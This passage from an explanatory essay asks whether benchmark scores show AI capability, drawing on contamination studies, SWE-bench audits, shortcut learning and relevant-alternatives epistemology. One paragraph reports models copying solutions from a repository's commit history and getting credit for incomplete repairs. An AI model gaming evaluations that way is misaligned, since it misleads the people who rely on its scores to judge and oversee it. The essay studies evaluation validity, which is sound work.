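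The contract model might have been trained on a website that contained the 1,000 labelled clauses. The lawyers might have taken most of their unfair clauses from old contracts, so that the model could identify them by their archaic wording. Or the scoring program might check only whether the correct label appears somewhere in the answer. A model that answered "unfair" to every clause would then score 100%, because "unfair" contains "fair".

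### How far a high score favours the capability

Suppose that before seeing the score, the evaluator gives a probability of 0.7 to the model's having the capability and 0.3 to its having memorised the answers. Either kind of model would very likely score high, say with probability 0.9. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the model is capable, given the high score:

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.7

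The score has left the evaluator exactly where they started. Now suppose the lawyers write a fresh set of clauses, which a capable model would pass with probability 0.9 and a reciting model with probability 0.05. If the model passes, the calculation becomes:

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05) ≈ 0.98

A score supports the claim of capability only against rival explanations that predict a different score. The fresh test works against recall because a model reciting memorized answers would probably fail it, but it is much less useful against an explanation under which the model would also pass. Suppose the evaluator splits the 0.3 equally between recall and a shortcut, and that a model using the shortcut would pass the fresh test with probability 0.9. A pass then raises the probability of capability to only about 0.82, and it also raises the probability of the shortcut, from 0.15 to about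 0.17.

Each rival explanation of a high score therefore needs its own test. For each way a model could have succeeded on the original items, the table shows whether the model would still score high after various changes.

| Source of the high score | Reworded items | New items from the same source | New items on which the usual clue misleads | Same items, scoring repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
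| Capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recalled answers | Often | No | No | Yes |
| Shortcut | Usually | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exploited scoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Recalled answers

Public test items easily end up in training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports a search for benchmark items in DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web pages gathered over a decade. It classed as contaminated 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. This does not show that any particular model memorised them, and outsiders usually can't check what a model was trained on because most leading developers do not release their training data (*Test of Time*, 2025). *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of how well benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, considers contamination likely even when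 developers have good intentions, and warns that partial answers and closely related material can also spoil a result.

Evaluators therefore look for signs of memorisation in a model's behaviour, for example by asking it to reproduce the test. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) cites a study in which Kıcıman and colleagues showed that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset for causal reasoning. Evaluators can also compare a model's results on questions published before and after its training data ends, or on original and altered questions.

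The most direct approach is to write new questions. GSM1k is a set of new problems written to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a public set of grade-school arithmetic problems. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) notes that some model families lost up to 8% in accuracy on the new problems, while others lost almost nothing.

Opoku and Banahene took 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from ARC-Challenge and had a language model write two new versions of each. It changed the names and sentence structures in the arithmetic problems but kept the numbers and answers. Five small open models did about as well on the new wordings as on the public ones. Across the ten combinations of model and benchmark, the advantage of the public wording ranged from −2.5 to 4.5 points, and none was distinguishable from zero. In four combinations the data rule out an advantage of much more than five points,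 but in two an advantage of about 20 points remains possible. A limit on answer length made far more difference than the wording. When the researchers let one model, Qwen2.5-7B, write longer answers and accepted another answer format, its score on the public arithmetic problems rose from 71% to 93%, and there was still no gap between the public and new wordings.

These results are less reassuring than they look, because the audit can miss much of the benefit of cheating. Opoku and Banahene tested this by deliberately training four models on the public wording of a hundred items. Accuracy rose by 25 points on those items, compared with items that had not leaked, and by 19 points on rewordings that the models had never seen. The audit compares the two wordings, so it would detect only the six-point difference. It would therefore miss about three-quarters of the benefit, although this estimate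 is rough, with an interval from half to all of it.

Rewording is therefore a weak test for recall. If a reciting model would pass a reworded test with probability 0.7, a pass raises the evaluator's probability from 0.7 to only 0.75. The five open models showed almost no gap, which shows that they did not depend much on exact wording but is little evidence of whether they had seen the problems before. They were also not the large commercial models that most people use.

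A lower score on altered items can wrongly suggest contamination, since the new versions may be harder. Opoku and Banahene cite Xiao and Cheng's reanalysis of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, in which even uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower after the items were paraphrased. Their own audit included 100 privately written items, each with its own rewordings, to measure how much rewording alone changed the results.

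*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) describes an audit that deleted, rewrote and perturbed parts of test questions. In the audit, models differed greatly in how much their scores depended on cues that might come from contamination, so two models with the same score may deserve different degrees of confidence.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard measure of progress in AI programming for a year and a half, suffered from both contamination and faulty scoring. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and must write its own repair. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken. OpenAI introduced the benchmark in August 2024, after three engineers independently reviewed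 each of 1,699 candidate tasks. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Most of the flawed tasks had tests that required something the description never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score at the time.

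Faults like these lower scores, but they also make some successes suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Success on this task is evidence that the model recalled information about later versions of Django, because a skilled programmer who had never seen them would almost certainly fail.

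OpenAI then looked for contamination in three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It gave another model, GPT-5, the reference solution to each task and 15 turns to try to get the tested model to reproduce it. For the strongest cases, a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced details of the task description and the exact lines the repair had changed. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

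All three models had evidently seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not say how many. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that the company published its findings without its verdicts on individual tasks. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how much of an 80% score came from recall. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real programming, but its examples cannot establish that. They are a good reason to distrust the score, but they do not show how inflated it is.

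Recall is a known problem on other programming tests too. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study of two older benchmarks, in which Riddell, Ni and Cohan found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' results on the problems most and least similar to their training data. Some of that gap may not come from memorisation, since familiar kinds of problem are often easier. Developers have begun to mention memorisation in footnotes to their announcements, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.7, but they still report the scores.

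### Marks for work not done

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete reference solution. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Many of the faults again penalise correct work, but some reward incomplete work because the tests check too little of what the task requires. An AI-assisted review found this second fault in 4.1% of the tasks, and human reviewers found it in 9.4%. The human figure would mean that a model could get credit for an incomplete repair on nearly 70 tasks.

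The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from a project's commit history (the record of past changes to its code) instead of writing their own. New tasks would not expose this if their solutions were also in the history. The research group Epoch AI explains in *SWE-bench Verified* that when it runs this older benchmark, it removes the later history and cuts off network access so that models cannot look up the human solutions.

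Even a secret test may produce contaminated scores. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and argues that keeping the test set private addresses only one. Another kind, which it calls acquired contamination, depends on what happens in a particular run, so a benchmark's makers cannot certify at release that later scores will be free of it.

To find out whether a model exploited flaws in the scoring, an evaluator has to examine how it got its marks. They can read a sample of its work, or tighten the checks and score the same answers again. They can also test a program that obviously lacks the capability. On the contract benchmark, a one-line program that always prints "unfair" would reveal the fault by scoring high.

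### Shortcuts

New test items don't expose a shortcut if they contain the same clue. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studies this problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model might recognise this by working out who paid whom, or it might assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words. That assumption wrongly implies that the first sentence also entails "The actor was paid by the judge". It would rarely have failed in training, though, because MNLI, a standard training set for the task, has 2,158 examples that support it and only 261 that contradict it.

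McCoy and colleagues wrote a test called HANS to detect whether a model follows such rules. It covers word overlap and two more specific rules, with 10,000 examples for each. Each rule gives the wrong answer on half of its examples. The researchers used only verbs that had appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions, so that unfamiliar grammar would not explain a failure.

All four models tested scored high on MNLI's own test. On HANS, they were almost always right where the rules gave the right answer, but where the rules misled, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases. Guessing would have given 50%, so the models were making the errors that the rules predict, not just failing on unfamiliar sentences. BERT, the best language model of the four, was right 0% of the time when the subject and object changed places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and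 "The lawyer called the judge".

Yet BERT had done well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues suspect that BERT had the necessary information, but that training on MNLI did too little to make the model use it. Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data reduced the failures.

In 2020, several teams reported AI systems that could detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Their training data typically combined Covid-positive images from one source with Covid-negative images from another, so a system could label every image correctly by recognising its source, without detecting the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models on data combined in the same way. Their 408 positive images came from an online collection drawn largely from figures in scientific papers,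 and their 112,120 negative images came from a single US hospital.

The models did very well on held-out images from these sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better. The drop also persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid in it, so healthier-looking lungs among the Spanish patients don't fully explain it.

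To find out what the models were using, the researchers mapped which parts of each image influenced the result. The maps often highlighted the small markers that radiographers use to label left and right, which differed in style between the two sources. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the model's odds of Covid for the negative image rose about a millionfold, more than in almost all of 1,000 swaps of random patches. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the odds.

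Testing at a new hospital exposed much of the problem, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it might miss some. The patient's position in the image was a misleading clue in both collections, so it could also help a model in Valencia. A model might also use the patient's sex, if more men than women had Covid in both places. Such a model would pass the external test without detecting any sign of disease.

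### Whether enough shortcuts amount to the capability

One might object that lawyers use clues too. An experienced lawyer reads a clause more carefully if it mentions "sole discretion", and nobody concludes from this that the lawyer can't judge contracts. If a model had learned thousands of clues that together gave the right answer on almost every clause, it is not obvious what ability it would lack.

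Harding and Sharadin partly agree. As with Kevin's vases, they would accept a trick that never failed as the ability itself, and they doubt that a sharp line separates parroting surface patterns from being capable. A model can store the surface patterns of an enormous body of text efficiently by representing the more abstract structure behind them, and researchers have found signs of such representations in real models. A large enough collection of shortcuts might therefore develop into something better. But a collection that would fail on some possible cases is still not the ability, except in a setting where those cases never occur.

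The number of shortcuts a model needs therefore depends on the contracts the advice service will handle. Where the remaining errors fall also matters. Suppose two models each misjudge 1% of clauses. The first model's errors are scattered among difficult clauses. The second relies on clues that are missing from one letting agent's leases, and it misjudges every clause in those leases. Their average scores are identical, but the second is useless to that agent's tenants. To tell the models apart, the evaluator has to look for the kinds of clause on which the clues might fail.

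### Mechanism and performance

Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that a benchmark for a capability must distinguish the mechanism behind that capability from other ways of getting a high score. A benchmark fails this requirement if a system can pass without the mechanism, or if the benchmark cannot distinguish systems with the mechanism from those without it.

Kalaitzidis raises this problem with a proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for AI that learns autonomously. They suggest comparing a system with people on how many attempts it needs to learn a new task, and with children on how many hours of speech it needs to learn a language. Kalaitzidis replies that a system could match the human figures without correcting itself through real-time feedback from its environment. One of the theories the proposal draws on treats this kind of self-correction as essential to learning.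 Anyone who accepts the figures as proof of the capability is assuming that any system with the right outputs has it.

Some philosophers would largely accept that assumption. According to computational reliabilism, as Vandenburgh (2023) describes it in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, people are justified in believing an algorithm's outputs if it is usually right in the setting where they use it. On this view, a model's reliance on patients' shoulders matters only if it makes the model less accurate in that setting. The view is appealing partly because anyone can count errors, while the inner workings of these models are hard to interpret.

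Vandenburgh objects that reliability can be too easy to achieve, since a model that never reports a rare disease is nearly always right. A reliabilist can answer by counting missed cases separately, which still measures performance. Vandenburgh's deeper objection is that a model that relies on the wrong features may be right only by luck, like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock, and so cannot give its users knowledge.

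Kalaitzidis says *The Evaluation Trap* would be refuted if standard benchmarks predicted behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well as tests designed to identify mechanisms, since there would then be no reason to prefer those tests. This makes the dispute narrower than it appears, because a reliabilist can also welcome better predictions. The older cases favour Kalaitzidis on this criterion. A hypothesis about how the language models worked predicted their failures on HANS, while high scores on MNLI did not. Both sides should therefore agree that an ordinary test score is not enough evidence of how a system will behave in new conditions.

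They still disagree about systems that would perform equally well everywhere but work differently inside. Whether that difference matters depends on the claim being made. Kalaitzidis acknowledges that the method presupposes capabilities defined by their mechanism, and autonomous learning may be one of these. But "finds the unfair clauses in clients' contracts" is a claim about results. If a model was right about every clause that a client could bring, the advice service would have no reason to reject it, even if it judged clauses in a way that no lawyer would recognise.

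But the service can't test every such clause, so it has a reason to care how the model works. If the model's verdict changes when a clause's terms are altered but not when its language is modernised, the evaluator has some reason to expect sound verdicts on untested clauses. The accuracy of the X-ray models in Valencia could not have provided such a reason, because some of it may have come from the patients' position in the image.

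## Which alternative explanations must be ruled out

An evaluator can always think of another explanation for the contract model's score of 960. The model may have recalled the labels or picked out archaic wording, or its developer may have hired a lawyer to answer in the model's place. Testing the model on new clauses helps rule out recall, but nobody tests for every alternative. If knowledge required ruling them all out, no evaluator would ever know how a model got its score, yet if it required no checks, anyone who had read the score would know as much as the most careful auditor. Philosophers seeking a position between these extremes have often started from an example set in a zoo.

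### Zebras and painted mules

In *Epistemic Operators* (1970), Fred Dretske describes a parent who takes a child to the zoo, sees several zebras in a pen marked "Zebras", and tells the child what they are. Most people would say that the parent knows they are zebras. If they are zebras, then they are not mules that the zoo authorities have cleverly painted. But the parent hasn't asked the staff or looked closely enough to notice paint, and the stripes and the sign don't rule out painted mules, because both would be there in either case. Dretske thinks the parent knows that the animals are zebras but doesn't know that they aren't painted mules, even though he grants that such a fraud is implausible.

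The contract model's score is like the stripes, because a model that recited the labels would have scored high too.

Dretske's account of the case became known as the *relevant alternatives* theory. An alternative to a claim is any possibility incompatible with it. On this theory, a person who knows a claim must be able to rule out the relevant alternatives, but not every alternative. The parent can see that the animals aren't antelopes, and at an ordinary zoo only alternatives of that kind are relevant.

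Which alternatives matter can depend on the contrast a speaker has in mind. Someone who knows that *Lefty* killed Otto can rule out George and Mike, while someone who knows that Lefty *killed* Otto can rule out that Lefty only injured him. Otto's dead body is good evidence that he wasn't only injured, but hardly any evidence that George didn't kill him. Similarly, 960 right answers are excellent evidence that the contract model judged the clauses rather than guessing at random, which would have got about 500 right. They are poor evidence that it judged the clauses rather than recalling the labels.

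Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, describes knowing as a matter of telling things apart. In his example, Sam sees Judy in the street and recognises her, but he often mistakes her identical twin, Trudy, for her. If it is a relevant possibility that the woman is Trudy, Sam doesn't know that she is Judy, even though she is. An evaluator who can't tell a capable model from one that is reciting memorised answers is in the same position, if recitation is a relevant possibility.

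### What makes an alternative relevant

Dretske defines an alternative as relevant if it might have come about, in the existing circumstances, had things not gone as they did. For example, Brenda skips dessert. If she had ordered one, she might have eaten it, but she wouldn't have thrown it at the waiter, so throwing it isn't a relevant alternative. In a footnote, he admits that the definition is not very illuminating and that he isn't sure he can make it more precise.

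Stine (1976), in *Skepticism, Relevant Alternatives, and Deductive Closure*, worries that "might have" makes too many alternatives relevant. She counts an alternative as relevant only if there is some reason to think that it is true, not just that it could be. Almost any model could have seen almost any test, but it is harder to find a reason to think that this model saw this test.

Goldman says that an alternative's likelihood, its similarity to the actual situation, and what the speakers have been talking about all affect whether people take it seriously. Students who have just discussed Descartes's evil demon may worry about possibilities that would never occur to them at a zoo. Goldman presents these as facts about people's psychology and leaves open whether the meaning of "know" determines one correct set of alternatives.

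According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology*, Stewart Cohen held that an alternative is relevant if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it is likely enough. If enough of the zoo's animals are painted mules, that possibility is relevant whether or not the visitor has heard about them. The second is that the visitor lacks sufficient evidence to deny it. The context determines what counts as "enough" and "sufficient".

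*Elusive knowledge* (Lewis, 1996) contains the most detailed proposal. Lewis defines knowledge so that a person knows a claim if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which the claim is false, except those that the people discussing the matter are properly ignoring. Evidence eliminates a possibility only if the person would have had different experiences or memories in that possibility. Lewis gives rules for what people may properly ignore.

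| Rule | Content | Application to the contract model |
|---|---|---|
| Actuality | Nobody may properly ignore what is actually the case | If the model recited the labels, the evaluator doesn't know that it judged the clauses, however careful they were |
| Belief | Nobody may properly ignore a possibility that the person believes, or ought to believe, to a high enough degree | An evaluator who has good evidence of leaks should give recall some credence |
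| Resemblance | If a possibility strikingly resembles one that people may not ignore, they may not ignore it either | If this model recited a similar test, recall matters on this one too |
| Reliability | People may presume that perception, memory and testimony are working | The evaluator may take the lawyers' word that the clauses are new |
| Method | People may presume that a sample is representative and that the best explanation is true | The evaluator may treat the clauses as typical |
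| Conservatism | People may ignore what everyone around them ignores and expects others to ignore | The evaluator may ignore a lawyer secretly answering for the model |
| Attention | People are not ignoring a possibility that they are attending to | A colleague who asks about leaks makes them relevant to that conversation |

Reliability, Method and Conservatism only permit us to ignore possibilities, and that permission is easily lost. Jurors may normally ignore the possibility that a marvellously trained dog fired the fatal shot, but not if the victim's mortal enemy was the world's greatest dog trainer. Similarly, the evaluator may no longer presume that the clauses are new if one of the lawyers used to work for the model's developer and still sends it documents. Lewis also thinks that a lower degree of belief is enough to make a possibility relevant when a mistake would be disastrous.

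### Three claims that conflict

The zoo case leads to a puzzle, which takes this form for the contract model:

1. The evaluator knows that the score came from the capability.
2. That the score came from the capability entails that it did not come from recalled answers.
3. The evaluator is not in a position to know that it did not come from recalled answers.

Each claim can seem true, but they conflict given *closure*, the principle that anyone who knows one thing, and knows that it entails another, is in a position to know the other. If the evaluator knows where the score came from, and knows that this rules out recall, then they are in a position to know that recall didn't produce it.

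The entailment is about where the score came from, not what the model can do. A model that can find unfair clauses may still have recited the labels from memory, just as a student who is good at long division may still have copied the answers to a test. A score can also be mixed, with 600 answers from judging the clauses and 360 from memory. The entailment therefore holds only if "the score came from the capability" means that judging the clauses produced nearly all the right answers, in which case recall did not produce them.

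*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test in which Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced, word for word, 96.3% of the problems in the programming benchmark HumanEval together with their reference solutions. ERNIE originally scored 100%, but its score fell to 3.66% when the researchers counted every leaked problem as wrong. The model might have been able to solve many more than 3.66% of the problems without having seen them, but its score on the leaked problems is not good evidence that it could.

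### Four ways out

A sceptic gives up the claim that the evaluator knows where the score came from. Even Lewis, who is not a sceptic, points out how odd it sounds to say that someone knows something but hasn't ruled out every way of being wrong about it. The usual objection is that this reasoning would rule out too much knowledge. The evaluator wouldn't know that the model got 960 right, since a hacker might have altered the results file, or even that any lawyers labelled the clauses. Lewis thinks we are surer that we know many ordinary things than we are of any premise in an argument that we don't. This is a good reply when applied to zoo visitors, but it is weaker for evaluators, because it isn't obvious that people know how language models get their scores. Someone could therefore reject scepticism in general and still be a sceptic about public benchmarks.

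Dretske accepts both the claim to knowledge and the admission of ignorance about recall, and rejects closure. He defends this by analogy with explanation. Suppose someone paints their pink walls green because the pink clashed with their couch. If they painted the walls green, it follows that they didn't instead paint them white and shine green lights on them. But the clash doesn't explain why they didn't choose the white paint and green lights, which would also have solved the problem. An explanation of one fact need not explain everything that fact entails, and Dretske thinks evidence for a claim can likewise fail to support some of what the claim entails. On his view, an animal's stripes can be evidence that it is a zebra without being evidence that it isn't a painted mule. He concedes that analogy is a weak form of argument.

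Without closure, an evaluator could truly tell a client, "I know that the model got this score by judging the clauses, but I don't know that it wasn't reciting the answers." Most clients would take the second half as a retraction of the first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* discusses strange statements like this under the heading "abominable conjunctions". Closure also explains how people learn by deduction, for example that tomorrow is Saturday because today is Friday. Stine objects that Dretske ignores the mules when asking whether the parent knows that the animals are zebras, but considers them when asking whether the parent knows that they aren't mules. She regards this as close to changing the meaning of a word halfway through an argument, and thinks closure survives if the set of alternatives stays the same throughout.

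Dretske gives up closure, but he agrees that a person who knows something must be able to rule out the relevant alternatives. So even if he is right, his position helps the evaluator only when recall isn't one of them.

A third response is that the evaluator may know that the model didn't recite. Vogel, in *Are There Counterexamples to the Closure Principle?*, gives this response to the zoo case. The parent knows that zoos generally show genuine animals, that painting a mule would be a lot of trouble, and that nothing suggests anyone has done it. This is good evidence against painted mules, although it doesn't come from looking at the stripes. Vogel adds that the parent needs this evidence even to know that the animals are zebras. A driver who sees a striped, horse-like animal in a pen on a ranch in the American West has the same visual evidence as the parent, but it is far from clear that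 the driver knows it is a zebra. Carter and Pritchard develop a related idea that keeps closure. They distinguish the alternatives that a person must be able to tell apart by perception from those that the person can exclude on other rational grounds.

This response works well for the evaluator, who has more evidence about a test than the score. The score rules out guessing, and records of when the lawyers wrote the clauses and who has had access to them can rule out recall.

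Background evidence is often statistical, and statistical evidence may not be enough for knowledge. Vogel asks readers to imagine that they parked a car a few hours ago on a side street in a large city. Most people would say they know where it is. But thieves steal hundreds of cars every day, and many people would hesitate to say they know that nobody has stolen this one. Vogel compares the car to a lottery ticket. However good the odds that a ticket will lose, its holder doesn't seem to know that it will, partly because nothing distinguishes it from the ticket that wins. Contamination of public tests is more like car theft than mule-painting, because it happens often, for ordinary reasons, to tests much like the one being used. An evaluator who knows only that most tests escape contamination may therefore not know that theirs did.

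Stine keeps closure differently. She thinks people know what they take for granted in normal circumstances, without needing evidence for it. Someone who lives in Oxford knows that they live there, though they have probably never verified it. One objection is that this rewards carelessness, since an evaluator who never thought about leaks would also take it for granted that there were none. Stine would reply that the evaluator knows this only if there is no reason to think a leak occurred, so her view depends heavily on what counts as a reason.

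The fourth response, *contextualism*, is that the standard for "knows" varies with the conversation, somewhat as the place "here" refers to varies with where the speaker is. Piazza and Dolcini (2020), in *Possibilities Regained*, restate Lewis's definition as a claim about the word: a person satisfies "knows that p" in a context if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which p is false, except those that people in that context properly ignore. So "we know how the model got its score" may be true in a routine meeting about a well-guarded test and false in an audit that takes a leak seriously. Closure holds within each conversation. The three claims appear to conflict because the third raises a possibility that speakers were ignoring when they accepted the first.

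Lewis illustrates the mistake with a joke. He says "pigs fly", then correctly says that what he just said had fewer than three syllables. If he then adds that what he just said had fewer than four, he is wrong, because "what I just said" now refers to the longer remark. Nobody would conclude from this that a number can be less than three without being less than four.

Contextualism also deals with a puzzle that Lewis attributes to Saul Kripke. If the evaluator knows that the score came from the capability, then any evidence to the contrary must be misleading. By closure, the evaluator is in a position to know this, so it seems they could discard a contamination report unread. Lewis replies that once the report arrives, the evaluator is no longer ignoring contamination, and so loses the knowledge that would have justified discarding it.

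But the Rule of Attention makes knowledge too easy to destroy. A rival company could deprive the evaluator of knowledge just by mentioning leaks, without evidence of any. Lewis accepts this kind of consequence and even says that an imaginative person would have known more with less imagination. Someone who dislikes this can amend the definition so that evidence needn't rule out possibilities people *could* properly have ignored, whether or not they did. Lewis considers the dispute over this amendment a standoff. With or without the amendment, an evaluator can't gain knowledge just by keeping quiet about contamination, because the rules of Actuality, Belief and Resemblance apply even when nobody mentions it.

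### The same score on a public and a private test

Suppose two evaluators test the same model and each gets 960 out of 1,000. In both cases the model did judge the clauses. One evaluator used a benchmark that had been on the web, with its labels, for two years before the model's training ended. The other used clauses that lawyers wrote after training ended and kept on their own computers.

On the public test, recall is relevant by any of the proposed criteria. It is fairly likely, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web. It is also very similar to the actual situation, since a single page in the training data could have led the model to recite the answers. And people in the field often discuss contamination. So although the evaluator's belief about where the score came from is true, it isn't knowledge unless they have further evidence against recall.

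The model could have recited answers on the private test only if someone had leaked the new labels and the developer had secretly retrained it on them or given it access to them during the test. Without any sign of this, such a leak is about as far-fetched as the painted mules, so the evaluator can ignore it. The possibility of recall then no longer prevents the same score from giving knowledge, though shortcuts still could.

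Dretske, Stine, Vogel and Lewis could all accept these verdicts, but they would disagree about whether the second evaluator also knows that the model didn't recite. Dretske would say the evaluator doesn't know this. Stine and Vogel would say the evaluator does, for different reasons, and Lewis would agree until someone brought up the possibility that the model recited. None of them needs to settle this to say that the private test puts the evaluator in a better position. So for an evaluator choosing between tests, the dispute about closure matters less than which alternatives are relevant.

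Even when a test is kept private, a model may eventually succeed on it by recalling the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a common arrangement in which a benchmark's makers publish one set of items for developers to experiment with and restrict access to another. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted items may reach a model indirectly, for example through datasets that contain copies or through training on the outputs of another model that has seen them. A leak that is far-fetched when the test is new may therefore become a relevant possibility after years of repeated evaluations.

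The first evaluator can get stronger evidence by testing the model on fresh clauses. In the earlier calculation, where recall was the only rival explanation, a pass reduced the probability of recall from 30% to about 2%. This doesn't eliminate recall by Lewis's strict definition, because a reciting model might have passed by luck and the evaluator would have seen the same result. The evaluator must still properly ignore that possibility. Other philosophers require less. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some views require enough evidence to know that the alternative is false, while others require only very good reason to believe it is false. The fresh test may well eliminate recall by the weaker of these standards.

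On Lewis's view, the test is still worth running. If he looks around his study and doesn't see his cat, Possum, he may know that Possum isn't there, even while ignoring the possibility that the cat is shut in a desk drawer. If he also opens the drawers, he knows it *better*, because his knowledge depends more on eliminating possibilities and less on ignoring them. He is also more likely to keep that knowledge if someone later asks about the drawers. Similarly, an evaluator who has run the fresh test is in a better position when a client asks about leaks.

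### Whether there is an independent test of relevance

These verdicts would be worth little if the theory let people call an alternative irrelevant whenever they wanted to credit someone with knowledge. Ernest Sosa has argued that the theory is ad hoc without criteria of relevance. Brogaard (2003), in *Adhoccery in Epistemology*, calls this the most serious difficulty Sosa raises for it. Some of the theory's own definitions are open to this objection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske later described a relevant alternative as one that a person must be in a position to exclude when they know the claim. We can't apply that description unless we already know what knowledge requires. The encyclopedia adds that no account of what makes an alternative relevant is widely accepted.

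Lewis's rules are more informative, but they have an important gap. If a person's evidence doesn't eliminate a possibility, that possibility resembles the actual situation in one respect, because the person has the same evidence in both. If that resemblance counted, the Rule of Resemblance would make every sceptical fantasy relevant. Lewis therefore excludes it, but he admits that this exception seems ad hoc and says he doesn't know how to avoid making it. *The New Relevant Alternatives Theory* (Vogel 1999) calls the theory as it then stood "deeply defective", both as a reply to scepticism and as an account of what people know.

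Brogaard replies that the same criticism applies to most rival theories that make knowledge depend on facts outside the person's awareness, including Sosa's. That is a fair point against those theories, but it doesn't give the evaluator a criterion.

Documented rates of contamination look like a promising way to decide which alternatives must be ruled out, because they don't depend on whether anyone wants to credit the evaluator with knowledge. They can show that recall on a public test is a real possibility, which is the kind of reason Stine asks for. They can also provide probabilities for Cohen's criterion. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* cites a 2024 study that found contamination of up to 91.8% on popular multilingual benchmarks. Dismissing recall on those benchmarks as far-fetched would be a factual mistake.

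The rate for a particular model on a particular test is much harder to determine. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports how much of each of 20 benchmarks four models wrote out word for word. These figures are for a selection of them:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
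| HumanEval+ (programming) | 2.4% | 2.4% | 7.9% | 6.1% |
| OpenBookQA (knowledge) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average for HumanEval is about 46%, which is far from the figure for any of the four models. An evaluator who wants a rate for the contract model could look at models from the same developer, models released in the same year, or benchmarks of legal text, and might get very different answers. Statisticians call this the problem of the *reference class*, the group of cases whose rate is applied to a new case. To choose the group, the evaluator must judge which cases are relevantly similar, which is the kind of judgement the rate was supposed to replace.

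The figures also depend on how the researchers looked for leaks. They counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question and answer, ignoring differences in capitalisation and spacing. A model that had memorised the answers in other words would get 0%, so the zeros for MATH-500 don't show that the models were never trained on it. The method may also overcount leaks. All four models appeared to leak between 12% and 15% of WinoGrande, a reasoning test, but its items come in closely matched pairs, and a model might produce one sentence of a pair because it was trained on the other.

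Even if we knew exactly how common recall is, we still wouldn't know how common it must be to count as relevant. For Cohen, that depends on the context. On Lewis's view, a one-in-a-thousand chance can matter if the case strikingly resembles the one that went wrong. He uses this to explain why people don't know that their lottery tickets will lose. Gardiner's *Relevance and Risk* offers relevant alternatives as a rival to the view that numerical probability best models how strongly evidence supports a belief. The dog trainer example shows why someone might want a rival. Trained dogs hardly ever shoot people, but a specific fact about the victim's enemy can make that possibility relevant. Similarly, if the contract model's developer turned out to have bought a copy of the lawyers' clauses, the evaluator would have to investigate recall, however rare it was among other models.

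Evaluators can report what they have checked without waiting for philosophers to agree on which alternatives must be ruled out. Lewis thinks "I know" is a quick and sloppy way to say which possibilities one's evidence has eliminated. An evaluator can be more precise by telling the advice service that the model passed a test on clauses written after its training ended, that two lawyers read a sample of its answers and found no fault in the scoring, and that nobody has tested whether it relies on archaic wording. The service's staff can then decide whether to ignore that last possibility.

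## Whether success under good conditions is enough by default

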